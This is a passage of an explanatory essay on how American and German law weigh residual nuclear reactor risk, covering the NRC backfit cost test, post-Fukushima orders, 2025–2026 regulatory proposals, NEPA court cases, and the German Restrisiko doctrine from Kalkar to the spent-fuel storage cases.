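The increase in protection must be substantial as well as worth its cost. Under its guidelines, the NRC normally drops a proposal that lowers the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in 100,000 a year, unless the building that contains the reactor is also likely to fail early. The NRC might therefore not require the $200,000 modification even if its benefits far exceeded its cost.

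The result depends most on the estimate of accident frequency. If the modification lowered that frequency by one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the benefit would be $5.2 million, which exceeds the $3 million cost. Engineers estimate such frequencies by combining the failure rates of individual components, and they can easily miss a way for many components to fail together. A precise price per person-rem doesn't help much if the frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten.

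### The test after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off both external and backup power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. The NRC's rules for a loss of power expected most American plants to cope for four or eight hours. At Fukushima, several reactors on the same site lost power for days.

The NRC set up a task force of senior staff, which reported in July 2011. It found that American reactors could safely continue to run, but it described the requirements for accidents beyond a plant's original design as a patchwork built up over time. Some were binding, while others were voluntary industry programmes that the NRC didn't routinely inspect. The task force's first recommendation was to replace the patchwork with a coherent framework in which adequate protection would cover some of these more extreme accidents. That would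 have exempted a category of safety measures from the cost test. In 2014 the commissioners declined to adopt the framework their staff had developed from this recommendation.

They did act on many of the specific proposals, and each time they had to choose a legal basis:

| Measure | What the NRC decided | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and portable equipment to cool fuel after a long loss of power | Ordered, March 2012 | Adequate protection |
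| Reliable vents for reactor containments similar to Fukushima's | Ordered, March 2012 | Adequate protection |
| Water-level gauges for spent fuel pools | Ordered, March 2012 | Exemption from the backfit rule |
| Vents that also work after core damage | Ordered, June 2013 | Substantial gain that justified its cost |
| Filters to trap radioactive material in those vents | Not required | Failed to win approval as a cost-justified improvement |
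| Guidelines for managing a severe accident | Left voluntary, 2015 | Gain not shown to be substantial |

At Fukushima, nobody knew for days whether one of the spent fuel pools still held enough water, and crews diverted effort to it that they needed elsewhere. A water-level gauge doesn't cool anything, though, so its effect on accident frequency is hard to calculate. The commissioners thought the gauges were plainly worth having. They exempted the order requiring them from the backfit rule, without calling the gauges necessary for adequate protection or claiming that the numbers justified them.

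The staff's calculations did not show that the measurable benefits of filters exceeded their cost, mainly because the estimated accident frequency was so low. The staff recommended filters anyway, arguing that plants should have several independent barriers in case an estimate is wrong. The commissioners refused to order the filters in 2013 and abandoned work on a possible rule two years later. These decisions apply the cost test reasonably if one trusts the estimated frequencies, but the staff wanted filters because they doubted those estimates.

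The orders on adequate protection were also less absolute than the legal test suggests. The NRC gave operators until as late as the end of 2016 to have the portable equipment and plans in place, and let the reactors run in the meantime, so it apparently accepted that a measure necessary for adequate protection could wait. It could defend the delay by pointing to the low chance of such an accident within a few years.

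In 2019 the commissioners turned the main orders into a permanent rule. It kept the requirements for cooling strategies and pool gauges, and older plans for large fires and explosions. The staff's draft would also have required operators to protect the portable equipment against the earthquakes and floods estimated for each site in studies the NRC had ordered after Fukushima. The commissioners voted three to two to remove this requirement. Under the final rule, the equipment needs reasonable protection only against events as severe as those the plant was originally designed to withstand, although the NRC can demand more at an individual plant through the backfit process. A plant whose flood estimate has risen can therefore comply with the rule while keeping its emergency pumps where the higher flood would reach them.

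### Executive Order 14300

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order cannot repeal section 182(a), so the NRC must still secure adequate protection regardless of cost. But it can influence what the agency counts as adequate and how much the agency asks for beyond that. As of November 2026, most of the important changes were still proposals.

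Requirements above adequate protection are easier to remove because the agency chose to impose them. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the NRC, acting under a related order, proposed an expiry date for its aircraft impact rule. Since 2009 the rule had required designers of new reactors to assess a crash by a large airliner. The NRC had adopted it to improve on protection that was already adequate. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline, last updated in September 2026, dates the final version to 8 April 2026.

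The radiation proposal of July 2026 affects many more plants. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the proposal would replace the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) with a graded system of numerical limits. ALARA succeeded the standard that Peach Bottom's opponents relied on. NRC officials argued that it had produced open-ended, subjective demands at very low doses, and the chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that the aim was to lower safety.

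The executive order had also directed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any extra dose, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency kept the model, rejected a system based entirely on fixed "go/no-go" limits, and considered its existing dose limits sufficient for adequate protection. The model also matters for the person-rem calculation, because adding up tiny doses across a large population makes sense only if tiny doses do some harm. If doses below some threshold did no harm, much of the 5 million person-rem in the example might not count, and even the $200,000 modification could fail the cost test.

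Keeping the model while dropping ALARA creates some tension. If the model is right, people exposed below the limits still bear some risk, and without ALARA operators would have less of a duty to reduce it. The NRC can answer that reducing very small risks is not worth the effort.

A second proposal from July, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, comes closer to the boundary of adequate protection. It would define "design basis events" and "beyond design basis events" and use numerical thresholds to sort accidents between them, so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks". According to Power Magazine, the events in the first category determine which equipment needs the most stringent treatment. Moving an event to the second category could therefore weaken the protection against it without any mention of cost. Better data could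 justify such a move, but before 2011 many engineers would not have thought it very credible that several reactors could lose power for days.

The proposal would also let companies build reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified the site. This resembles the weighing that the Maine Yankee opponents wanted, except that here a favourable result would relax a restriction. The NRC says it also considered the economic and national security benefits of more nuclear power when drafting the proposal. The 1987 decision allows this above the level of adequate protection. An objector could argue that using those benefits to lower the level itself would be an indirect way of considering cost, and no court appears to have ruled on this yet.

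The same proposal would make it harder for the NRC to order changes to already certified designs during construction, by removing "increased standardization" as a permitted reason. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for a final rule, while the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 26 February 2027.

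The NRC may revise the backfit rule itself next. In *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, Hale (2026) writes that one aim of a further proposal from September is to change how the NRC "establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities", which section 50.109 governs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline gives 31 March 2027 for the final version of what appears to be this proposal, so the existing backfit tests will probably apply until at least then.

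The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order lets companies reuse test data and analysis from reactors authorised by the Departments of Energy and Defense as evidence in their applications. Morgan Lewis reports that the rule takes effect on 25 November 2026. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* records objections from UCS and others, and commenters' fears that safety standards might fall. The NRC responded by adding a subsection confirming that applicants must meet the same requirements as before and that it will still review each application independently. The thoroughness of those reviews will depend on its staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

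The NRC is also narrowing the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that had been noncommittal about the breeder reactor near Detroit. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published on 17 November will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and would no longer review the NRC's safety research every three years. It would also lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. That authority gives independent experts a formal way to tell the NRC that a rule is wrong even if every plant complies with it.

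## Environmental review as a second weighing of risk

Before it licenses a reactor, the NRC must comply with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) as well as the Atomic Energy Act. NEPA requires the agency to study how the reactor might affect its surroundings, including in an accident, and to publish the study. At Maine Yankee, the agency weighed the residual risk in its environmental review, which the D.C. Circuit relied on. The NRC later argued that a plant's compliance with the safety rules made part of the study unnecessary. A court rejected that argument in 1989, but the NRC has since found lawful ways to do much of the study once for all plants.

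### A duty to study

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", which include granting or renewing a reactor licence. The agency must prepare an environmental impact statement describing the harm a project may do and the alternatives to it. Courts check whether the agency took a "hard look" at both, but not whether it reached the right decision, because the Supreme Court has held that NEPA prescribes a process and no particular result. An agency may therefore approve a project after publishing a finding that it will do serious damage. It must discuss measures that would reduce the damage but need not adopt them, and it may ignore effects that are "remote and speculative".

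NEPA therefore covers risks that the safety rules do not address, but it does not require anyone to reduce them. In the backfit example, a good environmental study would report that the $200,000 modification was worth making even if the safety gain was too small for the NRC to require it.

The D.C. Circuit held in 1971 that meeting environmental standards does not replace environmental review under NEPA. *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* concerned a nuclear plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Under the AEC's rules for applying NEPA, its licensing boards would not independently assess an environmental effect, such as water pollution, if another agency had certified that the plant met the relevant standards. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the court, held that this was unlawful. An agency that certifies a discharge checks only whether the damage exceeds a permitted amount.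 Damage just within the limit may still be considerable, and the certifying agency does not weigh it against the benefits of the plant's electricity. Only the AEC was responsible for the whole project, so only the AEC could make that comparison.

In 1972, Congress narrowed the ruling for water pollution by barring agencies from using NEPA to second-guess discharge limits set under the new clean-water statute. Wright's point about certificates still holds elsewhere.

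### Limerick and the design changes nobody considered

Other agencies had set the standards at issue in Calvert Cliffs, whereas in the Limerick case the NRC argued that its own safety finding made further study unnecessary.

The Limerick plant has two reactors about 25 miles from Philadelphia, and the NRC expected some seven million people to be living within 50 miles of it by 2000. A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, took part in licensing hearings that lasted 95 days. It wanted the NRC to consider severe accident mitigation design alternatives, which are changes to a plant that would not prevent a severe accident but would make its consequences less serious. One was a filtered vent, which releases pressure from the reactor building while trapping radioactive material. (The commissioners declined to order similar filters after Fukushima.)

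The NRC's view of severe accidents had changed several times by then. In 1971 the AEC proposed treating them as so unlikely that a plant's environmental study could leave them out, and the agency followed this approach through the 1970s. Research from 1975 suggested that the risk was greater than people had thought, and in 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the NRC told its staff to include severe accidents in environmental studies. In a 1985 policy statement, it concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and that hearings on individual licences should not consider design changes to address such accidents.

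Limerick's impact statement contained a long estimate of the risk of a severe accident, but did not examine design changes that might reduce the harm. The NRC's Appeal Board refused to consider the omission. It reasoned that NEPA "could not logically require more than the safety provisions of the Atomic Energy ...".

The commissioners let that decision stand. James Asselstine dissented, citing the NRC's own estimate of a 50-50 chance of an accident at least as severe as Three Mile Island within 20 years. He considered this risk unacceptable, particularly for plants near large cities. If about a hundred reactors were running, the estimate works out to roughly 3.5 in 10,000 per reactor each year, more than three times the agency's later benchmark for core damage.

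Limerick Ecology Action won in the Third Circuit. Judge Becker (1989), writing for the court in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, found nothing in the Atomic Energy Act or NEPA to suggest that a finding of adequate protection settles the NRC's duties under NEPA. Congress had told agencies to comply with NEPA "to the fullest extent possible", choosing those words over a draft that would have left agencies' existing responsibilities unchanged. The Appeal Board had cited *Citizens for Safe Power* for support, but Becker quoted the D.C. Circuit's remark in that case that conformity with the safety standards does not make risks automatically acceptable.

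That seems right, because adequate protection is a minimum. An official can correctly find that a plant meets the minimum without knowing whether a modest vent would halve the harm from an accident. Finding that out requires comparing the plant's design with alternative designs.

The NRC also relied on its 1985 policy statement, but an agency has to defend a policy statement whenever it applies one, and the Appeal Board had treated this one as final. When the NRC's lawyers told the court that the statement was not binding, Becker replied that the agency "cannot have it both ways".

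The agency also relied on *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), in which the Supreme Court had let it decide by rule, once for every plant, that permanent waste storage would have no significant environmental effect. But the NRC had assumed that the waste from all plants would go to a common repository, so the effect did not depend on where any one plant stood. The risk *R* of a severe accident does, because its probability *p* is multiplied by its consequences *C*:

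$$R = p \times C$$

Suppose two identical reactors are equally likely to have a release. A release would expose seven million people at one site and 700,000 at the other. If everyone exposed receives the same dose, the risk at the first site is ten times as high, and a filter that traps the release is worth about ten times as much there.

Finally, the NRC's lawyers called severe accidents remote and speculative, but the agency had not made that finding in the case. Such a finding would have been odd, because the NRC had spent $50 million studying severe accidents and Limerick's owner had spent tens of millions preparing for one.

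The court sent the question of design changes back to the NRC but did not order any changes. It rejected the group's claims that the study should have dealt separately with sabotage and with economic damage occurring more than a year after an accident.

The NRC's staff finished the missing analysis in August 1989, six months after the decision in the opponents' favor. Judge Brown (2016) recounts in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the staff judged the risks of severe accidents at Limerick "acceptably low" and found no new information that cast doubt on the original findings. Travers (2000) reported in *Denial of Petition (PRM 51-7) for Rulemaking* that similar reviews at Calvert Cliffs and Arkansas Nuclear One, by contrast, had each identified improvements whose benefits exceeded their cost. Both plants had been running under the NRC's safety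 rules for more than two decades.

### One finding for every plant

An American reactor licence lasts for up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 more. By the end of 2024, the NRC had renewed the licences of 85 of the country's 94 operating reactors at least once. To avoid repeating the same environmental study dozens of times, the NRC published a *generic environmental impact statement* for renewals in 1996. In it, the NRC identified 92 issues and resolved 68 for all plants. The other 24 needed further study for at least some plants.

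The NRC divided the subject of severe accidents between these groups. It found that the "probability-weighted consequences" of severe accidents, the *R* in the formula above, were small for every plant. But it had not finished looking for weaknesses at individual plants, so it still required one study of possible improvements for each plant. It called these improvements *severe accident mitigation alternatives*, a term meant to cover procedures and training as well as design. Plants that had already had such a study, including Limerick, did not need another.

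In 1999 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to drop even that requirement. When the NRC renews a licence, its safety review deals mainly with ageing equipment, because the agency presumes its ordinary regulation keeps the rest of the plant safe. The institute argued that the environmental review should be equally narrow.

This resembled the NRC's own argument at Limerick, but the agency's staff now opposed it. Travers, who headed the staff, advised the commissioners to refuse. He wrote that the NRC could not leave an impact out of the environmental review merely because it had left the subject out of the safety review. A renewal authorises the whole plant to run for another 20 years, and without one the plant would have to close. He also did not recommend trying to settle the matter by a generic rule, which would take about five years and might fail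 for lack of evidence.

The NRC came closer to a generic rule in 2024, when it revised the impact statement. For all plants, the revised statement resolved 59 of 80 issues and treated the impact of severe accidents as small. A plant that had already completed a study of possible improvements did not need to repeat it at a later renewal.

### Regulation as support and as substitute

A generic finding depends on assumptions about how plants will be run for decades, and one convenient assumption is that operators will follow the rules. The D.C. Circuit limited reliance on this assumption in *New York v. NRC* (2012), which concerned the NRC's finding that reactors could safely store spent fuel in pools for decades after their licences expired. The agency had dismissed the danger of leaks on the grounds that earlier leaks had done little harm and its monitoring and compliance programme would guard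 against new ones.

The court held that earlier leaks did not settle the risk over the extra decades. "Merely pointing to the compliance program" could not support a scientific finding that future leaks would do no significant harm. A compliance programme sets out what operators should do about a leak, but its existence does not show how often they will miss one or where the water will go if they do. The court threw out the NRC's rule, and for about two years the agency stopped making final licensing decisions that depended on it.

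The NRC then wrote a new generic study of how leaks might start, spread and go undetected. The study still relied on monitoring, but only as one reason to expect that operators would notice a leak. The D.C. Circuit accepted this in a 2016 follow-up case, also called *New York v. NRC*.

Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, tried to use the 2012 decision to challenge the revised impact statement of 2024. They argued that the NRC had neglected ageing components and climate change, both of which could make severe accidents more likely. The NRC's model assumed that components would keep failing at a constant rate, because its rules require operators to manage ageing. The objectors saw this as the same reliance on a compliance programme that had been at issue in the 2012 decision.

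The D.C. Circuit disagreed on 21 July 2026. Judge Garcia, writing for the court in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), distinguished between using regulation to support an analysis and using it to replace one. In 2012 the NRC offered its programme in place of a study of future leaks. In 2024 it studied the harm from severe accidents directly, in an appendix of more than 100 pages, and cited its rules to justify one assumption in that study.

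The distinction is sound, but a study can depend heavily on a single assumption. Here, the objectors doubted the assumption that the rules keep old components from failing more often. NRC staff had identified gaps in their knowledge of ageing in 2014, though years of further research and new guidance followed. Like opponents in a licensing hearing, the objectors had to overcome a presumption, and the court wrote that they had offered "no concrete basis" for believing that the oversight would fail.

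The court was reassured by the NRC's margin for error. In 1996 the agency had used a deliberately high estimate of the risk and still called it small. The 2024 estimates were on average about 120 times lower:

$$R_{2024} \approx \frac{R_{1996}}{120}$$

This is a decrease of about 99%. The NRC mistakenly called it a "decrease of more than 10,000 percent", presumably meaning that the new estimate would have to rise by more than 10,000% to reach the old one. The NRC also identified factors that would raise the risk four or five times. Even with these fully counted, the old estimate is still about 24 times the new one.

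That is a large margin, but it can shrink quickly when several components become less reliable at once. Suppose an accident happens only if three independent safety components all fail. If ageing doubles each component's chance of failure, the accident becomes eight times as likely, which is well within the margin. If ageing makes each component five times as likely to fail, the accident becomes 125 times as likely, which exceeds the factor of 120. Nobody in the case produced evidence of ageing that severe. Still, 120 is an average, so some plants must have a smaller margin.

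The court treated climate change similarly. The NRC had found that floods and storms generally add much less to a plant's risk than earthquakes and fires. The agency also relied on the margin, its rules requiring plants to withstand natural hazards, and its promise to revisit the generic study every ten years. No party had offered an estimate in which worse storms would substantially reduce the margin.

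The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made the NRC's case easier. The Court upheld the approval of a railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, although the agency had not fully studied the additional drilling and refining the line might cause. It told judges to defer to an agency's choices about the breadth and depth of an environmental study as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". In *Beyond Nuclear*, the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC's decision not to model ageing and future storms in more detail fell within that zone.

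The 2012 decision still stands, because the court distinguished it and repeated that an agency must consider every important aspect of a problem. An agency that relies only on its compliance programme should still lose. But once an agency has done a serious study, an objector who thinks it should have looked harder will probably need a competing estimate to win.

### Trying to reopen the finding

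Garcia wrote that a generic finding is "not a permanent bar" to considering a particular plant's circumstances. Applicants must report new and significant information, and objectors can ask for a waiver of the rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had already asked for a waiver at Limerick.

Exelon, which by then owned the plant, applied to renew its licences in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. It relied on the 1989 study of design changes. The NRDC argued that this study was out of date because engineers had since developed better equipment for reactors of Limerick's type and the surrounding population had grown. A licensing board agreed to hear part of the argument. The commissioners overruled it, ruling that the NRDC was really challenging the rule that exempts plants with an earlier study.

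The remaining option was a waiver, which the NRC grants only if applying the rule would defeat its purpose, the rule-makers did not consider the special circumstances, those circumstances are unique to the plant, and the waiver is necessary to address a significant safety problem. The NRDC's request failed the uniqueness condition. Technology and populations change around every plant with a study from the 1980s, so the NRC treated evidence that Limerick's study was out of date as a complaint about the rule. Anyone who objects to the science behind a safety rule faces the same difficulty.

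The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2016. Brown admitted the NRDC's predicament was "worrisome" at first glance. The NRC had conceded at oral argument that it had rarely, if ever, granted a waiver. The NRDC could have petitioned for a new rule, as the commissioners had suggested, but this can take years, and it was unclear whether the group could have had the renewal suspended in the meantime. The commissioners told their staff to examine the NRDC's information, and the staff explained why it did not change their conclusions. But the NRDC was never a party to the case, so it could not ask a court to review the substance of that explanation.

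Brown upheld the NRC mainly because studies of mitigation are a small part of its regulation. The NRC also looks for improvements continually through other programmes, and Exelon had made several at Limerick since 1989. Each one reduced what the next could achieve. These are decent reasons to expect little from a second study, although nobody can be sure without doing one.

The outcome at Limerick is still peculiar, because the plant's opponents had to win in court to get the 1989 study, and their victory meant the plant didn't need a new one at renewal. The first licence dates from 1984 and had a 40-year term, so with a 20-year extension the study may have to serve until 2044, when it will be 55 years old.

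### Whether the study must cover terrorism

The Third Circuit accepted in 1989 that nobody could yet estimate the risk of sabotage. Objectors raised the issue again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and two appeals courts disagreed about it.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected the NRC's four reasons for refusing to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a proposed spent fuel storage facility at Diablo Canyon in California. The NRC had argued that an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, that nobody could calculate the likelihood, that NEPA does not require worst-case analysis, and that a public process was the wrong place for security secrets. The court found it hard to see how the NRC could call an attack remote and speculative while putting so much effort into defending against one. Becker had made a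 similar argument about the money spent on severe accidents.

The Third Circuit took the opposite view in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), a case about renewing the Oyster Creek reactor's licence. The court held that a terrorist's independent act breaks the causal link between the NRC's decision and the harm. It added that the NRC had assessed the matter anyway in the generic study, where the agency had concluded that sabotage would do no more damage than the severe accidents it had already examined. New Jersey objected that the study ignored the plant's particular vulnerabilities. As Brown recounts, the court told the state to seek a waiver or a new rule.

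The generic finding does not quite answer the question. An attack may well do no more damage than an accident, but the NRC rated the impact of severe accidents as small because they are so unlikely, and nobody can calculate the probability-weighted harm of an attack without estimating how likely one is. The Ninth Circuit's ruling also has a difficulty, since an agency that can't estimate the likelihood of an attack can only describe the consequences and the defences. The NRC's staff did this for Diablo Canyon and found no significant impact, and the NRC won when the opponents sued again. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement, and the NRC follows the 2006 ruling only in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers.

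### The rules in 2026

The NRC is cutting back its environmental reviews, partly in response to Executive Order 14300. NRC's *Categorical Exclusions from Environmental Review* (2026), a final rule published on 30 March, revised the list of actions that need no individual study because they normally have no significant effect. On 24 April the NRC (2026) extended generic findings to new reactors, so applicants whose projects meet set conditions can rely on them for many of the environmental effects of building, running and dismantling a plant. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, reports that some effects still require study at each project and that the NRC will review the findings every ten years. The NRC made a similar promise about licence renewals in 1996 but took 17 years to issue its first revision.

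A broader proposal followed on 7 July, under which the NRC would study mainly the radiological effects it has power to regulate. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that dust, noise and ecological damage during construction would generally drop out, and that opponents could no longer raise them in hearings. Severe accidents involve radiation, so they should stay in the study. But Nuclear News' *NRC addresses NEPA proposed rule in public meeting* (2026) reports that the agency would no longer have to publish a draft impact statement. In the 2016 case, the NRC could point to public comments on such drafts as a way for outsiders to submit new information about a generic finding. Without a draft, the agency would need another way to receive that information in time.

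Attorneys general from several states asked the NRC to abandon the proposal, saying it would make the agency's reviews less thorough, in comments published by the California Attorney General's Office. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), argues that the ruling in *Beyond Nuclear* appeared to endorse several principles behind the proposal. The NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

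The NRC has finished its new hearing rules, which were still a proposal in March. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the rules apply to contested cases announced from 3 December 2026, and that disputes over licence renewals will usually follow a 12-month schedule. The NRC dropped a plan to make objectors argue the merits of a complaint before the agency had agreed to hear it.

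On 1 December, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would amend NEPA itself, and sent it to the President. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes the amendments as the most substantial since 1969. They include a 150-day limit on court challenges and restrictions on who may sue and what a court may order.

The bill would also make it harder for agencies to reconsider a project that already has all its permits. According to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA*, an agency could not suspend, reopen or materially alter a permit unless it proved that an exception applied. One exception covers new information about harm that is "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate". Evidence that a permitted radiation dose is too high would rarely fit that description, because it tends to accumulate slowly.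 Another exception covers action under any applicable law or regulation, which may be wide enough to preserve the NRC's existing powers over reactors. If it is not, the bill would do nearly the opposite of what Bazelon wanted at Maine Yankee, which was a low threshold for suspending a licence when the science changes.

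## Residual risk the public must accept under German law

Under German nuclear law, the licensing authority must ensure protection against a risk unless it is so remote that the public must accept it. German lawyers call such a remote risk *Restrisiko*, which translates as "residual risk" but has a narrower meaning. It excludes any risk that the operator must address given the state of science and technology, even if the operator has done nothing about it. An American official can start by presuming that a compliant plant is safe, but a German official must decide whether each hazard is *Restrisiko*.

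### The farm near Kalkar

The leading case concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial construction permit, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Section 7(2) of the Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the applicant takes every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology" to prevent damage, but it does not list the precautions. The higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for a technology that uses plutonium, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

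In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The judges agreed that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because the decision affects citizens' lives so deeply. But parliament had made that decision in the Act, and it could leave the technical detail to others. The judges compared three ways of writing a technical standard into a statute. If the law refers to "generally recognized technical rules", officials need only find out what most practising engineers think, but majority opinion lags behind new developments. A reference to the "state of the art" avoids this lag but makes the facts harder to establish. The Act goes further by also referring to science, so the authorities have to keep up with research that engineers may not have absorbed yet.

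The court thought rigid rules would be a "regression at the expense of safety". A statute that listed every safety device would reflect only what was known when parliament passed it, and operators could keep complying with it long after engineers had found better devices. The open standard gives citizens what the court called "dynamic protection" of their fundamental rights. The judges accepted that this leaves applicants less certain about what the law requires.

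They also read the Act as requiring that an accident be as improbable as possible, and more improbable the worse its consequences. They gave no formula. The simplest one that fits would hold the probability multiplied by the harm *C* at a constant *k*, so that the highest tolerable probability is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{k}{C}$$

If an authority tolerated a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, it could tolerate only 1 in 100 million for one that kills 10,000. The court did not require that exact proportion, and an authority that considers one enormous disaster worse than many small ones with the same total deaths would lower the tolerated probability more steeply. An operator also could not stop improving safety once it reached such a figure, because the Act demands the best possible protection.

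But the probability never reaches zero. The court held that the Act does not permit any "residual damage" from a plant, but that the authorities may license one even if they cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. German courts set the limit at "practical reason", which excludes events that someone can imagine but that no sensible person who knew the current science would plan for. It is therefore not enough for an objector to show that nobody can prove an accident impossible.

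### Danger, precaution and the remainder

The riverside plant below the old dam illustrates the three zones. If engineers expect the dam to fail in the next serious flood, the plant faces a *danger*, and even ordinary police law would require the state to act. If limited data from a preliminary study suggest that the foundations may be weakening, the risk calls for *precaution*. The chance that a meteorite will hit the dam is *Restrisiko*, or residual risk.

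The middle zone is wide, largely because of a 1985 judgment by Germany's highest administrative court on the first partial licence for a reactor at Wyhl, on the upper Rhine. According to the court's later summary (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2008), the judgment held that the precaution required by the Act goes beyond averting danger and extends to suspected dangers and even to a "potential for concern". An authority cannot rely only on engineers' experience. It must also consider protective measures on the basis of "merely theoretical" reasoning and make conservative assumptions where knowledge is incomplete.

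This partly addresses Judge Bazelon's fear in the Maine Yankee case that present knowledge might be wrong. If scientists have reason to suspect an error, a German authority must allow for it before anyone proves it, but the bare possibility of an error isn't enough.

Nuclear lawyers argue over the boundary between precaution and *Restrisiko* (residual risk). They seldom need to separate danger from precaution, because section 7(2) requires protection against risks in both categories.

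### What depends on the classification

If a risk calls for precaution, the authority may grant a licence only when the harm appears "practically excluded" by the current standards of science and technology. If the risk is *Restrisiko*, no one has to take measures against it, and neighbours cannot sue for them. German law has no equivalent here of the American middle tier, in which the regulator may order an improvement if the benefit justifies the cost. The classification of a risk therefore largely decides whether the operator must do anything about it.

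For years the authorities separated design-basis accidents, which a plant must be built to withstand, from rarer events beyond its design. They treated protection against the rarer events as within their discretion because those events were so improbable. A 1997 judgment of the Bundesverwaltungsgericht seemed to support them. It classed accidents too improbable to affect the design as *Restrisiko* (residual risk), so any measure against them merely "minimised" that risk and gave the neighbours no rights.

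The Bundesverwaltungsgericht abandoned that view in 2008. The court thought it absurd to require precaution against a mere potential for concern while leaving precaution against clearly recognised accidents to official discretion. It also pointed out that nobody can minimise *Restrisiko*, because it is by definition the "inescapable" risk that remains when no further reduction is possible. A plant can therefore stay within the radiation limits for every design-basis accident and still lack the precaution that the Act requires.

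For ordinary radioactive discharges, compliance counts for more. The dose limits define the most protection an individual can claim, so a neighbour has no right to make an operator that meets them reduce exposure further.

### Airliners and spent fuel

In the 2008 case, a man who lived about 6 km from the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant in northern Germany challenged a licence to store spent fuel there for 40 years, in up to 80 casks, until a permanent repository could take it. He feared that terrorists might crash an airliner into the building or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks. The lower court dismissed his claim because it thought protection against terrorism served the public as a whole and gave individuals no rights.

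The Bundesverwaltungsgericht disagreed, holding that a neighbour can insist on the required level of protection, though not on a particular wall or guard. To make that claim, he must describe a course of events that reveals a gap in the existing protection, is too likely to count as residual risk (*Restrisiko*), and could cause harm beyond the legal limit. The court added that a person's own risk does not change with the number of others who share it, so he keeps his claim even if an attack would threaten everybody in the area.

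The Federal Interior Ministry had assessed a deliberate crash as improbable but not ruled out in principle, and had therefore declined to treat it as *Restrisiko*. The court relied on that assessment and sent the case back for the lower court to examine whether the operator's and the state's measures together practically excluded the harm. The lower court then annulled the licence (OVG Schleswig, 2013).

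By then the Bundesverwaltungsgericht had decided a similar case about the fuel store at the Unterweser plant, in *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012). Two farmers who mainly produced milk feared that dairies would refuse it after even a small release of radioactive material. The licensing authority accepted that a deliberate aircraft crash called for precaution. It had concluded that radiation would stay below the evacuation level even if a fully fuelled Boeing 747 hit the store. It had not considered the larger Airbus A380, which had not yet flown when the authority granted the licence in September 2003.

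The authority argued that any deliberate crash was very unlikely, and that one involving an A380 was even less likely because there would be few A380s and their pilots would need special training. The judges found the first argument circular. Having decided that a crash required precaution despite its low probability, the authority could not cite the same low probability as a reason to ignore the largest aircraft. The judges dismissed the point about training because every airliner requires it. The 40-year storage period also began only in 2007, when the first cask arrived, so an aircraft that officials could foresee in 2003 was relevant. The omission might have been justified only if the design data for even a rough calculation did not exist yet. The lower court had not established whether the data existed, so the judges sent the case back.

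Precaution of this kind can involve construction work. In 2012, the environment ministry announced that operators and authorities had agreed to retrofit Germany's stores for highly radioactive waste against outside interference, including possible terrorist attacks (BMU, *Zwischenlager sollen nachgerüstet werden*, 2012).

### Low-level waste at Isar 1

Authorities have still classed some aircraft crashes as *Restrisiko*. Strahlentelex, a German newsletter on radiation, reported that Berlin's environment department classed a crash on the Wannsee research reactor this way because it estimated that one would happen around once in ten million years. Accident statistics can support such an estimate, but they are little help in estimating the risk of a deliberate crash, which depends on what the attacker wants to hit.

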